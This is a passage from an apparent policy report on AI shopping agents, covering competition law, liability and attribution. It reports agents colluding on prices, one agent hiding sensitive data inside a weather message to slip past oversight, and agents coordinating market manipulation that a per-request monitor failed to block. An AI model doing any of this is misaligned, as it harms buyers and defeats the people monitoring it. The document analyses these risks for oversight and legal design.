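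Using such an algorithm isn't illegal in itself. California's *AB 325* prohibits using or distributing one "as part of a contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. A second provision prohibits using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. For example, a marketplace might break this rule if it threatened to hide a dealer's listings unless the dealer's agent accepted the recommended price.

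The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under the Cartwright Act has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it now doesn't need to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a great deal in cases involving agents, because the best evidence is likely to be in their instructions and messages, which a plaintiff usually can't demand until the case has survived a motion to dismiss. At trial, the plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy or the coercion.

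Lawyers disagree about how much the California law adds. The law firm Pillsbury (2025) sees it as a sign of stronger and broader enforcement, while Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* (2025) suggests that it may cover only conduct that was already illegal. The second view seems right for the conspiracy provision, but the ban on coercion and the easier pleading standard could change who gets sued.

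### Agents that settle on a price by message

Suppose two dealers let their agents contact each other to trade spare parts. The agents begin to discuss phone prices, and both then list the same phone model at $200. If two sales managers had done this, a court would easily find an agreement or a concerted practice. When agents do it, the dispute is over whether their messages count as the dealers' conduct.

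The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem involving people in *VM Remonts* (2016), where competing bidders for a Latvian food contract had used the same outside adviser. It held that a firm is in principle liable for what its employees do. The firm is liable for an independent service provider's conduct only if it directed or controlled the provider, knew of its rivals' anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them, or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.

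Under this test, an agent that a dealer configures and runs looks more like an employee, while a specialist agent that the dealer's assistant hired from another company looks more like the outside adviser. Bristows, a law firm, reports that the CMA took a strict approach in March 2026, stating that firms are responsible for an agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar position on pricing algorithms that a firm controls.

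Liability in *Eturas* depended on what the travel agencies knew, but the case doesn't settle whether an AI agent's knowledge counts as that of the dealer using it. A dealer's agent may read every message from a rival's agent while the dealer reads none. If the agent's knowledge counts as the dealer's, the dealer has to monitor its agent's conversations or accept the risk of liability. If it doesn't, dealers have a reason not to look, which would be hard to defend.

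Messages that share sensitive information can also be hard to recognise. The CMA cites work by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents told not to share such information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. A dealer that read such a message would not notice the hidden information.

### Agents that only watch public prices

If the two dealers' agents never communicate and only respond to each other's listings, their conduct is fairly clearly legal in both the US and the EU. The Ninth Circuit repeated in *Gibson* that even consciously parallel conduct doesn't violate Section 1. In the EU, firms can adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, and the Court of Justice held in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* ruling that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. So if real firms' agents kept prices high without exchanging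 messages, as agents did in most of the experiments described earlier, that would not show a violation.

Competitors can use public prices to communicate. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines that had allegedly used a shared fare database to propose and answer price increases, partly through fares that weren't yet on sale. The airlines settled. An agent that listed a phone at $200 for a few seconds while nobody was shopping, then waited to see whether its rival did the same, could raise similar questions.

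In the UK, the CMA can also open a market investigation and address weak competition without proving that the firms reached a common understanding. It could, for example, restrict how sellers use one another's price data. This tool is better suited than the Chapter I prohibition to agents that overcharge without an agreement, but it doesn't punish past conduct.

### Should the law reach further?

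Supporters of broader liability argue that buyers pay the same high price whether sellers agreed on it or their software learned it. The law focuses on communication partly because people usually need it to collude, but software may not. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms themselves. An authority would examine how a program responds to rivals, and would not need to find evidence that the firms had communicated. MLex (2026) reported that a speaker named Walters argued at a Washington forum in March 2026 that even an algorithm that serves a single firm carries antitrust risk if it ends up stabilising prices.

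The American Antitrust Institute objects to *Gibson* on narrower grounds. Its *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) criticises the requirement that plaintiffs link the licences to a restraint in the hotel market. Dropping that requirement would extend liability in cases involving a shared supplier, but it wouldn't reach two dealers with separate agents.

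Opponents reply that responding to rivals is normal in competition. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in an *Amicus Brief* that automating a lawful practice doesn't make it unlawful. The Ninth Circuit said that firms don't have to ignore useful information just because their competitors also have it. Tran and Yu point out that even a seller that cares only about today's profit partly follows a rival's price cut. A rule against following a rival's price would also apply to that seller, and might discourage it from matching price cuts that help buyers.

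This objection applies less to Harrington's approach, which would target programs that punish a rival instead of all programs that react. But a ban on punishment would miss agents that keep prices high without punishing rivals, as one of Tran and Yu's trained pairs did. It would also require a small dealer to know how an agent it bought would react to events that haven't happened yet.

For agents that only react to public prices, the case for new penalties seems weaker at present than the case for powers like the UK's market investigations, which can lower prices without a court having to decide whether a program's behaviour broke the law.

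### Buyers who hold prices down together

Collusion by buyers can also be illegal. Article 101 prohibits agreements that fix purchase prices as well as selling prices, and in 1948 the US Supreme Court allowed beet growers to sue sugar refiners that had allegedly agreed on what to pay them. Such agreements harm sellers. For example, if five phone refurbishers had their agents agree never to bid more than $100 for a used phone, people selling their old phones would be paid less.

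Authorities actively enforce competition law against buyers, especially in labour markets, where firms buy people's work. In March 2025 the CMA found that five sports broadcast and production companies had broken competition law in a case about freelancers' pay rates, according to Legal Support Network's *Senior Counsel*.

Some joint buying is legal. The European Commission's guidelines distinguish buyers that negotiate openly as a group from those that secretly coordinate their offers while appearing to act alone. Buyers' agents could pool small orders to make collusion among sellers harder, as suggested earlier, but they would be legally safer if they told the sellers they were bidding together.

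Competition law is harder to apply to private consumers. Article 101 applies to "undertakings", which carry on an economic activity, so it doesn't cover a person who buys a phone for personal use. But a company that runs shopping assistants for a million people is an undertaking. If it instructed every assistant to refuse any price above $180, it would have considerable power over sellers even though its customers had never agreed on anything. *Gibson* suggests that separate contracts with one adviser don't amount to a conspiracy under US law, although a court might take a different view of a software supplier that controls the bids.

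### What regulators have advised

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), it warns that agents may collude without being told to, and that a network of agents can cause harm even if each one looks harmless. It also notes that the evidence of collusion comes from simulations and other controlled experiments. The paper isn't a policy statement, but all four regulators agree that existing duties apply to agents and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility.

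Lewis Silkin, a law firm, calls the paper strong on risks and light on remedies. The firm sees a tension between the paper's claim that existing rules are adequate and its description of harms those rules weren't designed for. The regulators' position is reasonable for agents that exchange messages, because the main problem there is proving collusion, but the criticism is stronger for agents that only watch public prices.

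In its guidance, the CMA tells firms not to share sensitive information with rivals through a pricing supplier, and not to let rivals' confidential data influence their prices. For language models, it suggests testing how different wordings of the instructions affect the results and explicitly instructing the models not to collude. The first suggestion fits the finding by Fish and colleagues that small changes in wording can raise prices considerably.

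This guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a firm that follows it can still break the law. It is mainly useful for showing what the CMA is likely to look for. A firm that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover.

### Bargaining that leaves no public trace

The CMA screens markets for signs of algorithmic collusion, which is easiest when sellers post their prices. According to an article whose abstract appears on PYMNTS, agents that bargain privately, for example over the last seat on a flight, could arrive at cartel-like prices without leaving evidence for an authority to find. The exchanges might be unrecorded or unreadable to people. Each buyer would see only their own final price, and different prices for different buyers would hide any pattern.

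Authorities have traditionally dealt with secret cartels by encouraging members to confess. The CMA offers leniency to firms that report their own involvement, which now includes exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Both depend on someone knowing that the cartel exists. If two agents settled on a price in messages that nobody read, their owners wouldn't know there was anything to report, and an investigator would need a reason to ask for the messages before anyone deleted them.

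## Who is liable when a delegated agent causes harm

A buyer who pays for a phone that never arrives wants the money back, and fining the seller doesn't return it. The buyer can't recover it from the software either, because under present law only a legal person can owe damages. That category includes people, companies and public bodies, but not programs. An agent may control a digital wallet, but the money in it belongs to someone else.

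In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons" with duties of their own, but no EU law followed. That status would hardly help the buyer unless someone also had to give the agent enough money to pay its debts.

Victims have to bring claims against the people and firms behind the agent. Liability rules differ between countries, so much of the analysis below depends on stated assumptions.

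### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline blamed its chatbot for giving a customer wrong information. The chatbot, on Air Canada's website, had told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out such claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

A tribunal in British Columbia took Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.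 It also concerned one firm's chatbot talking directly to a customer, so the tribunal didn't have to decide which of several firms was liable.

California has since written part of this reasoning into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that someone else was at fault, so each firm in a delegation chain can still blame the others.

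### Contracts that nobody read

If two agents agree on a sale and neither owner reads the messages, the owners can still have a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allows this, and every US state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The Massachusetts version, published by the state's General Court as *Section 14*, provides that the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

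The act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool. In their view, the intention required for a contract comes from the person who programs and uses the machine. They anticipated that software might later learn to act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but not always whose contract it is. The phrase "electronic agents of the parties" doesn't settle whether the specialist in the phone purchase was the agent of the buyer, the assistant provider or its own company.

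The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a non-binding template that countries may enact, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected (UNCITRAL, 2025). The articles don't define "uses", so several parties in a long chain of delegation might qualify.

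Article 8 protects a party whose system does something bizarre. The other side can't rely on the action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or should have known, that this party didn't expect it

Suppose a phone is worth $185 and the specialist agent offers $18,500 by mistake. The seller couldn't enforce the sale, because the buyer could hardly have expected that offer and any seller should realise it was a mistake. An offer of $195 would probably be binding. Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse breaking a legal rule.

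The second condition is harder to apply if only the seller's software saw the offer. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. No person had known about the trades as they happened, so the court looked at what the firm's programmer had known and intended. It found no attempt to exploit a mistake and held that the exchange had broken its contract. This approach suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to use with a language model, because nobody wrote down in advance how the model would respond to a given offer.

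### What Amazon v. Perplexity decides

Amazon has sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the resulting decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to the company's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Amazon argued that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court found that Amazon was likely to win and temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*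 (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon's refusal of permission mattered whether or not its customers had allowed the access.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer. The assistant is a tool, not a person, and Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. On the facts before the court, the customer accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The judge also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

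The decision, made at an early stage of the case, concerns only the meaning of "access" in two laws and does not give agents a right to shop anywhere. Judge Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) for what the assistant does. He also left open whether closer control over the assistant could count as access by Perplexity itself, and noted that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service.

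Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions customers have accepted. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can't see passwords.

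At a hearing in November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

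After the August ruling, the phone buyer probably isn't hacking if they send an agent to a listing site that bans agents, but they may be breaking a contract with the site and could lose their account. The ruling protected Perplexity from the hacking claim by treating the customer as the one who acts. If courts extended that idea to other kinds of claim, customers would have to answer for more of what their agents do.

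### Four routes to the people behind an agent

Different people can be liable under contract, agency law, negligence and product liability. The table simplifies how these would apply to a buyer's lost money.

| Route | What the buyer must show | Whom it reaches | Does it cover the price of the phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone broke a promise | The seller, or a provider that promised a service | Usually, unless valid terms limit the claim |
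| Agency law | Someone acted for another with real or apparent authority | The principal, and sometimes the go-between | Yes, by showing who is party to the contract |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused a foreseeable loss | Anyone who owed the buyer a duty of care | Often not, except after a careless false statement |
| Product liability | A defective product caused damage of a listed kind | The manufacturer, and sometimes others in the supply chain | Generally not |

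In agency law, "agent" has a narrower meaning than in computing: a person or company that agrees to act for someone else. The specialist's provider might be the buyer's legal agent and use its software as a tool, or it might only supply software that the buyer's side uses. The terms of service and the provider's actual conduct would both help a court decide which.

A negligence claim usually requires proof of more than a careless act and a loss. Courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial harm, partly because one mistake can cost many people money. *Moffatt* falls under a common exception for cases where a business carelessly gives false information to a customer who reasonably relies on it.

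The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss.

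### The phone that was sold twice

In this example, US sales law applies and no contract term shifts the loss. The buyer has paid $185 to the seller for the phone and a $15 fee to the specialist's provider, $200 in all. The other buyer then collects the phone.

Both buyers have a contract with the seller, because the seller's agent accepted both offers, even though the seller never knew about the second sale. The seller can fulfill only one contract and owes the other buyer compensation. The software providers normally aren't parties to the sale. But in US agency law, a go-between that doesn't reveal whom it is buying for can itself become a party to the contract. So if the specialist's provider is a legal agent and its software never identified the buyer, the seller could hold the provider to the purchase.

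Compensation should be enough to give the buyer what the seller promised, a phone for $185. Suppose a similar phone now costs $205 and the buyer pays the specialist another $15 to find it.

| | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the seller | $185 | $185 |
| First search fee | $15 | $15 |
| Replacement phone | – | $205 |
| Second search fee | – | $15 |
| Compensation from the seller | – | −$220 |
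| Buyer's final cost | $200 | $200 |

The $220 consists of the $185 refund, the $20 difference in price and the second $15 fee. The buyer can't also recover the first fee from the seller, since the buyer would have paid it anyway. A buyer who gives up on a phone could reclaim the $185 but would have a weaker claim to the $15 fee. The specialist's provider might owe that fee if it had promised to check that phones were still available.

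The seller loses only $35, because $185 of the compensation is the buyer's own money. The seller's agent kept no record of earlier promises, and the seller can try to recover the $35 from the agent's provider. If the provider's terms cap its liability at a monthly fee of $10, the seller bears the other $25.

Few people would sue over $220. If the buyer paid by credit card, the card issuer may reverse the charge. A completed blockchain payment normally can't be reversed, so the seller would have to agree to a refund.

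### When someone else is at fault

A buyer's carelessness doesn't always reduce the seller's liability. If the buyer forgot to give a delivery date, the seller still owes the same compensation for the double sale, because the missing date didn't cause it. But if the buyer forgot to say that the phone must be unlocked and the seller delivers exactly what the listing described, the seller has kept the contract. The buyer then bears the loss, unless the assistant's provider had promised to check for such gaps.

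If the specialist agent exceeds its authority, for example by agreeing to pay $260, two separate disputes arise. In the dispute with the seller, the buyer has to pay if the buyer's own side gave the seller good reason to think the specialist could spend that much. A signed payment mandate with a $200 limit would undermine that belief if the seller's agent could read it. If the buyer doesn't have to pay, the seller may be able to sue the specialist's provider for claiming authority it lacked.

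The other dispute is about who on the buyer's side pays for the mistake. A buyer who has to pay $260 for a phone worth $200 has lost $60. Under US agency law, an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The buyer could therefore claim the $60 from the assistant's provider, which could then claim it from the specialist's provider. This assumes that the assistant's provider is legally the buyer's agent and that its terms don't exclude the claim.

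If the seller ordered the deception, the buyer can cancel the sale and sue the seller for fraud, even though software told the lie, and a court may award punitive damages. The provider of the seller's agent is also liable for the fraud if it knowingly helped. A negligence claim against the provider for failing to prevent the fraud is less certain. A buyer's lawyer could cite the differences Wang and colleagues found between models told to cheat to argue that the danger was known and a safer choice existed.

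A defective model doesn't change the buyer's contract with the seller. If a model update made the seller's agent forget its promises, the seller still owes the $220. Product liability wouldn't help the buyer or the seller recover the money, because their losses are purely financial. But the EU directive covers the loss of private data, so if an agent erased the buyer's family photographs while preparing an old phone for sale, the buyer could claim against the agent's maker. If the fault was in the language model, its developer could also be liable as the manufacturer of a component.

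### Should the deploying firm pay for everything?

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) argues that at least one human or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Legal scholars and lawmakers disagree about who that should be.

Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares AI systems to employees. An employer pays for the harm its employees cause at work even if it supervised them carefully, and Lior would make those who put AI to work liable in a similar way. In the phone purchase, this would let the buyer claim a refund from the assistant's provider without finding out what went wrong further along.

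The provider would then have to recover the money from the specialist's provider, which would have to recover it from the seller. In a chain of ten firms, this could take nine more claims over the same $185, and each could cost more than $185 to pursue. Firms that deal with each other regularly could settle such claims in bulk, but in an open market two firms may deal only once.

If the specialist's operator is anonymous, the assistant's provider can't recover anything. Supporters of the rule can reply that the provider could have refused to hire an anonymous agent. Providers would probably start refusing, which would protect buyers but shut out honest newcomers that nobody can identify. The rule also fails if the deploying firm has no money, and it doesn't obviously apply to a person who runs a free model at home.

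The best argument for making a firm pay for a stranger's lies, even if the firm objects, is that it can choose its partners, hold back payment until delivery and add the remaining cost to its fees, while the buyer has little control over any of these.

### Should responsibility follow control?

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that because software has no intentions, the law should use objective standards, such as whether the people responsible for it took reasonable care. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that when a risky technology has two operators, such as the firm that decides to use it and the firm that keeps it updated and running, the one with more control over the risk should be liable. Amazon made a related argument when it attributed the actions of Perplexity's assistant to Perplexity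 because Perplexity's servers direct them.

Liability puts pressure on whoever can most easily prevent the harm. The provider of the seller's agent could have prevented the double sale with one database field, and it can hardly claim that such sales are unforeseeable now that researchers have published examples.

The drawback is that the buyer has to find out who controlled what. The expert group proposed making firms jointly liable if they supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit" and the victim can't tell which part failed. This works for a phone maker and its software supplier, but two agents that found each other in a public registry an hour earlier probably wouldn't count as a unit.

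The party with the most control over an agent may be anonymous or bankrupt, so holding it liable may not get the victim paid. Courts could instead hold marketplaces and payment companies liable, since they control who can trade and when sellers get paid. But those companies would then have to supervise the agents, which would make the market less open.

### Should operators have to carry insurance?

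In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability (liability without fault) and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators of other systems, which might well have included shopping agents, would have been liable only if at fault. The Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also supports strict liability and compulsory insurance. He focuses on disasters too large for any developer to pay for, but a small provider that owes refunds to thousands of buyers has the same problem on a smaller scale.

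Insurance is the best remedy when the liable party has no assets. If one phone sale in a hundred fails and each failure costs the insurer a $185 refund plus $50 in administration, cover costs at least $2.35 a sale, or about 1.3% of the price. This assumes that failures are independent. If 10,000 sellers use the same model and a faulty update makes every agent sell one phone twice, the insurer owes $1.85 million in refunds at once. Insurers could cap their cover or charge more for widely used models, but they have little experience with such losses.

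Insurance makes long chains of delegation easier to handle, because the buyer can claim from one insurer and leave the insurers to divide the cost. Anonymous operators remain difficult, since someone has to check that an agent is insured before dealing with it. Many countries have a fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers, financed by other drivers' premiums. A similar fund for agents would attract fraud if one person could open many accounts and claim for sales between them.

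For small purchases, the most workable rule seems to be that the provider the buyer deals with refunds the price first, backed by insurance or a deposit. Providers could then argue among themselves about which firm finally bears the loss, based on control and foreseeability. They have better records and more money at stake than any single buyer. Nobody has tested this arrangement on agents that trade with each other, and it would raise fees for buyers whose purchases go well.

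## Tracing an act back through the chain

Before firms can argue over who should bear a loss, they need to know what their agents did. If a purchase fails, they have to establish which agent acted, who authorised it, what limits applied and what happened. A payment record alone does not show most of this.

### Which agent acted

An agent identifier is a code that accompanies an agent's messages or purchases. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes using such codes to link an act to the agent, its user, its developers and the company that runs it.

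An investigator needs more than the software's name to trace an act, because a thousand buyers may be using the same specialist agent at once, and an attacker may have hijacked one of the copies. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, therefore propose an ID for each "instance", which is roughly one user's session with an agent. An ERC-8004 identity, by contrast, belongs to a registered agent and not to a session. An instance ID can link to safety documents and past incidents. If one agent starts another, the new agent's ID also links back to the first, so an investigator could follow the chain to the user who began it.

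An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Much of the defence relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the code to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message.

IDs would leave some gaps even if nobody could forge them. People who run their own agents have no provider to issue IDs, although Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue them, like the one that gives websites free security certificates. Users can also lend their IDs, or break the link between two sessions by copying the text of one into the other.

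The case for these IDs rests on hypothetical examples. In one, police use the IDs to trace scam calls by several agents back to a single user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might be able to do this by tracing internet addresses instead, in which case the IDs would only save time.

### Who authorised it, and within what limits

An ID doesn't show that the buyer asked for the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These existing standards let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or give a calendar app access to their flight bookings.

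Under the proposal, an agent carries three signed files, called tokens. One identifies the user and one identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A shop that trusts the company that handles the user's sign-in can check all three before it deals with the agent.

Most users would rather state limits in ordinary language, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things, and an attacker may trick a model into ignoring it. South and colleagues propose having a language model translate the user's words into formal rules about which files, sites or accounts the agent may use. The user would approve the rules and ordinary software would enforce them, so even an agent that had been tricked could not go beyond them.

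The translation is the weak point because users may overlook a mistake in it, and if the software asks for approval too often, they may start approving without reading. South and colleagues leave it to future work to test how reliably models translate such instructions.

### Signed mandates for payments

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification of the payment protocol that Google began, uses two signed mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies.

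A buyer who is present approves the final purchase, while one who will be away approves "open" mandates that set conditions, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase. Ordinary software, not a language model, must check that the purchase meets the conditions, and the buyer's approval screen must not depend on a language model either. The seller and its payment processor then issue receipts that record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

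*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a mandate can set, including named sellers, acceptable items, a price range and a total budget. Its sample mandate, for a pair of limited-edition sneakers, expires after one hour.

These conditions work better for buying new sneakers than a used phone. The mandate identifies items by code and sellers by name, but the phone buyer doesn't know which phone the agent will find or who will be selling it. The buyer could name a few sellers, but that would rule out most of an open market, and leaving sellers unnamed might give the agent more freedom than the buyer wants. Developers can define new conditions, such as "unlocked and working", but someone would still have to check that the phone meets them.

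A mandate's value as evidence also depends on whose key signed it. AP2 allows a trusted agent provider to sign in place of the buyer. The signature then proves that the provider vouched for the buyer's approval, which is weaker evidence if the buyer's dispute is with that provider.

### The phone purchase as a chain of permissions

AP2's current scope excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, but South and colleagues cover it. In their scheme, the second agent replies with its own formal reading of the limits, which the user or the first agent approves. The example below combines the two designs to show what a chain could look like, and doesn't describe an existing product.

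The buyer will spend at most $200 in total. The assistant needs $15 of that for the specialist's fee, so it sets the specialist's spending limit below $200.

| | Buyer's permission to the assistant | Assistant's permission to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $200, including fees | $185 |
| Permitted goods | One used phone, any of three models | One used phone, any of the same three models |
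| Permitted sites | Any | Two named listing sites |
| Expires | Friday, 6 p.m. | Wednesday, 6 p.m. |
| May hire another agent | Yes, one | No |
| Signed by | Buyer | Assistant |

Each permission contains the public key of the agent that receives it, and the second refers to the first. When the specialist tries to pay $185, the payment company can check that both signatures are valid, that the specialist holds the right key, that the second permission is no wider than the first and that the price is within both limits.

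Checking one branch of the chain does not ensure that total spending stays within the buyer's limit. Suppose the assistant breaks its instructions and hires two specialists, each with a limit of $185. Each permission looks narrower than the buyer's, but together they allow $370 of spending. Someone has to add up the payments, and AP2's budget condition likewise works only if the checking software keeps track of earlier payments.

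### What the signatures reveal

| What happens | Does the signed record reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The specialist agrees to pay $260 | Yes, the price is above both limits |
| The specialist buys on Thursday | Yes, its permission has expired |
| Someone changes $185 to $1,850 | Yes, the signature no longer matches |
| The specialist hires another agent | Yes, if that agent has to show its own permission |
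| The seller promises the phone twice | Only if someone compares the two sales |
| The seller's agent calls a cracked phone "like new" | No, though a signed description shows who made the claim |
| The buyer forgot to ask for an unlocked phone | No |
| A thief uses the specialist's secret key | No, the signatures look genuine |

In the double sale, the seller signs the details of each checkout under AP2, so two signed checkouts for one phone would be strong evidence against the seller. Each buyer holds only one of them, but a marketplace or payment company that received both could notice the match, unless the seller had listed the phone under two different codes.

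AP2 describes its mandates and receipts as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This evidence helps if the buyer and the assistant's provider disagree about the limit, but it doesn't establish that the product description was true or that a parcel arrived. Signing a vague instruction also doesn't make it clearer.

Signatures can harm an innocent person. If a thief's purchases carry someone else's genuine ID, the record points to the wrong user, who may lack the expertise to explain why. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

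### Records across organisations

Reid and colleagues explain why even honest firms may struggle to reconstruct a failure, in a framework that Australia's industry department published in August 2026 but has not adopted as policy. Attribution is mostly record keeping when one agent does a whole task, but when several agents share it, each has only part of the information, and a bad outcome may not be the fault of any single agent. A firm can log everything its own agents do and require logs from a partner by contract, but it may be unable to require them from an agent it meets on the open web.

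Reid and colleagues describe a range of controls from which each firm can choose according to its risks. The basic controls are identity systems, logs and shared records. They think one of the most useful additions is to have agents pass work to each other on fixed forms instead of in free text. They also suggest logging both what each agent received in a message and what it inferred from it.

In their example, an assistant passes on a request for a trip to Sydney as a short paragraph. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with blank fields for airport and cabin class would have prompted a question. In the phone purchase, a field marked "unlocked: yes, no or not stated" could expose the buyer's omission, which a signature would not do.

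The evidence for this control is indirect. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. In another study, by Barrak, a bad plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they received. These findings show that handoffs matter, but not how much a form would help. They also concern agents that were working together, whereas a dishonest seller's agent can fill in the whole form with false information.

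### When each request looks acceptable

Agents can act faster than people can review their actions, so some digital wallets automatically check each payment or trade before it goes through. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines what these checks can miss.

Li and colleagues had ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, trade on a simulated exchange for 72 rounds. Some agents' roles included instructions to promote a new digital token and then sell it, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent the scheme themselves. The researchers ran the market eight times, four of them with a wallet check, in which a language model judged each financial request and allowed, flagged or blocked it. Only a block stopped the request. The judging model could see some of the requesting agent's recent messages but not those of other agents, and it had no control over messages.

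The judge reviewed 5,435 requests and labelled 2,878 of them as possible misconduct, but blocked only 503 of those (17.5%). It blocked 46% of suspected pump-and-dump requests, in which traders talk up an asset in order to sell it, but only 11% of suspected coordinated manipulation.

Li and colleagues reconstructed one episode. A token's creator privately asked a promoter for help, the promoter publicly predicted large gains, and a third agent bought the token and cited the promoter's analysis. The judge blocked early attempts by the creator and the promoter to sell, then four more by the creator near the end. It flagged the creator's next attempt but did not block it, and by the end of that round the creator's holding had fallen to zero.

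That last step may be due more to the judge's inconsistency than to checking requests one at a time. A judge that had a record of its earlier blocks might have stopped the fifth attempt without knowing anything about the other agents. The link between the promoter's claims and the third agent's purchase is better evidence for the paper's argument, because the judge couldn't see that link when it reviewed the creator's requests. The same difficulty arises when a seller's agent promises the same phone twice, since each acceptance looks like an ordinary sale.

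The study can't show how accurate the judge was, because the judge supplied both the labels and the verdicts. The logs don't link a particular request to a particular change in holdings or show that the third agent lost money. Li and colleagues also didn't test a monitor that could see all the agents' messages and trades. In an open market, such a monitor would need data from many competing firms.

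### Privacy, pseudonyms and cost

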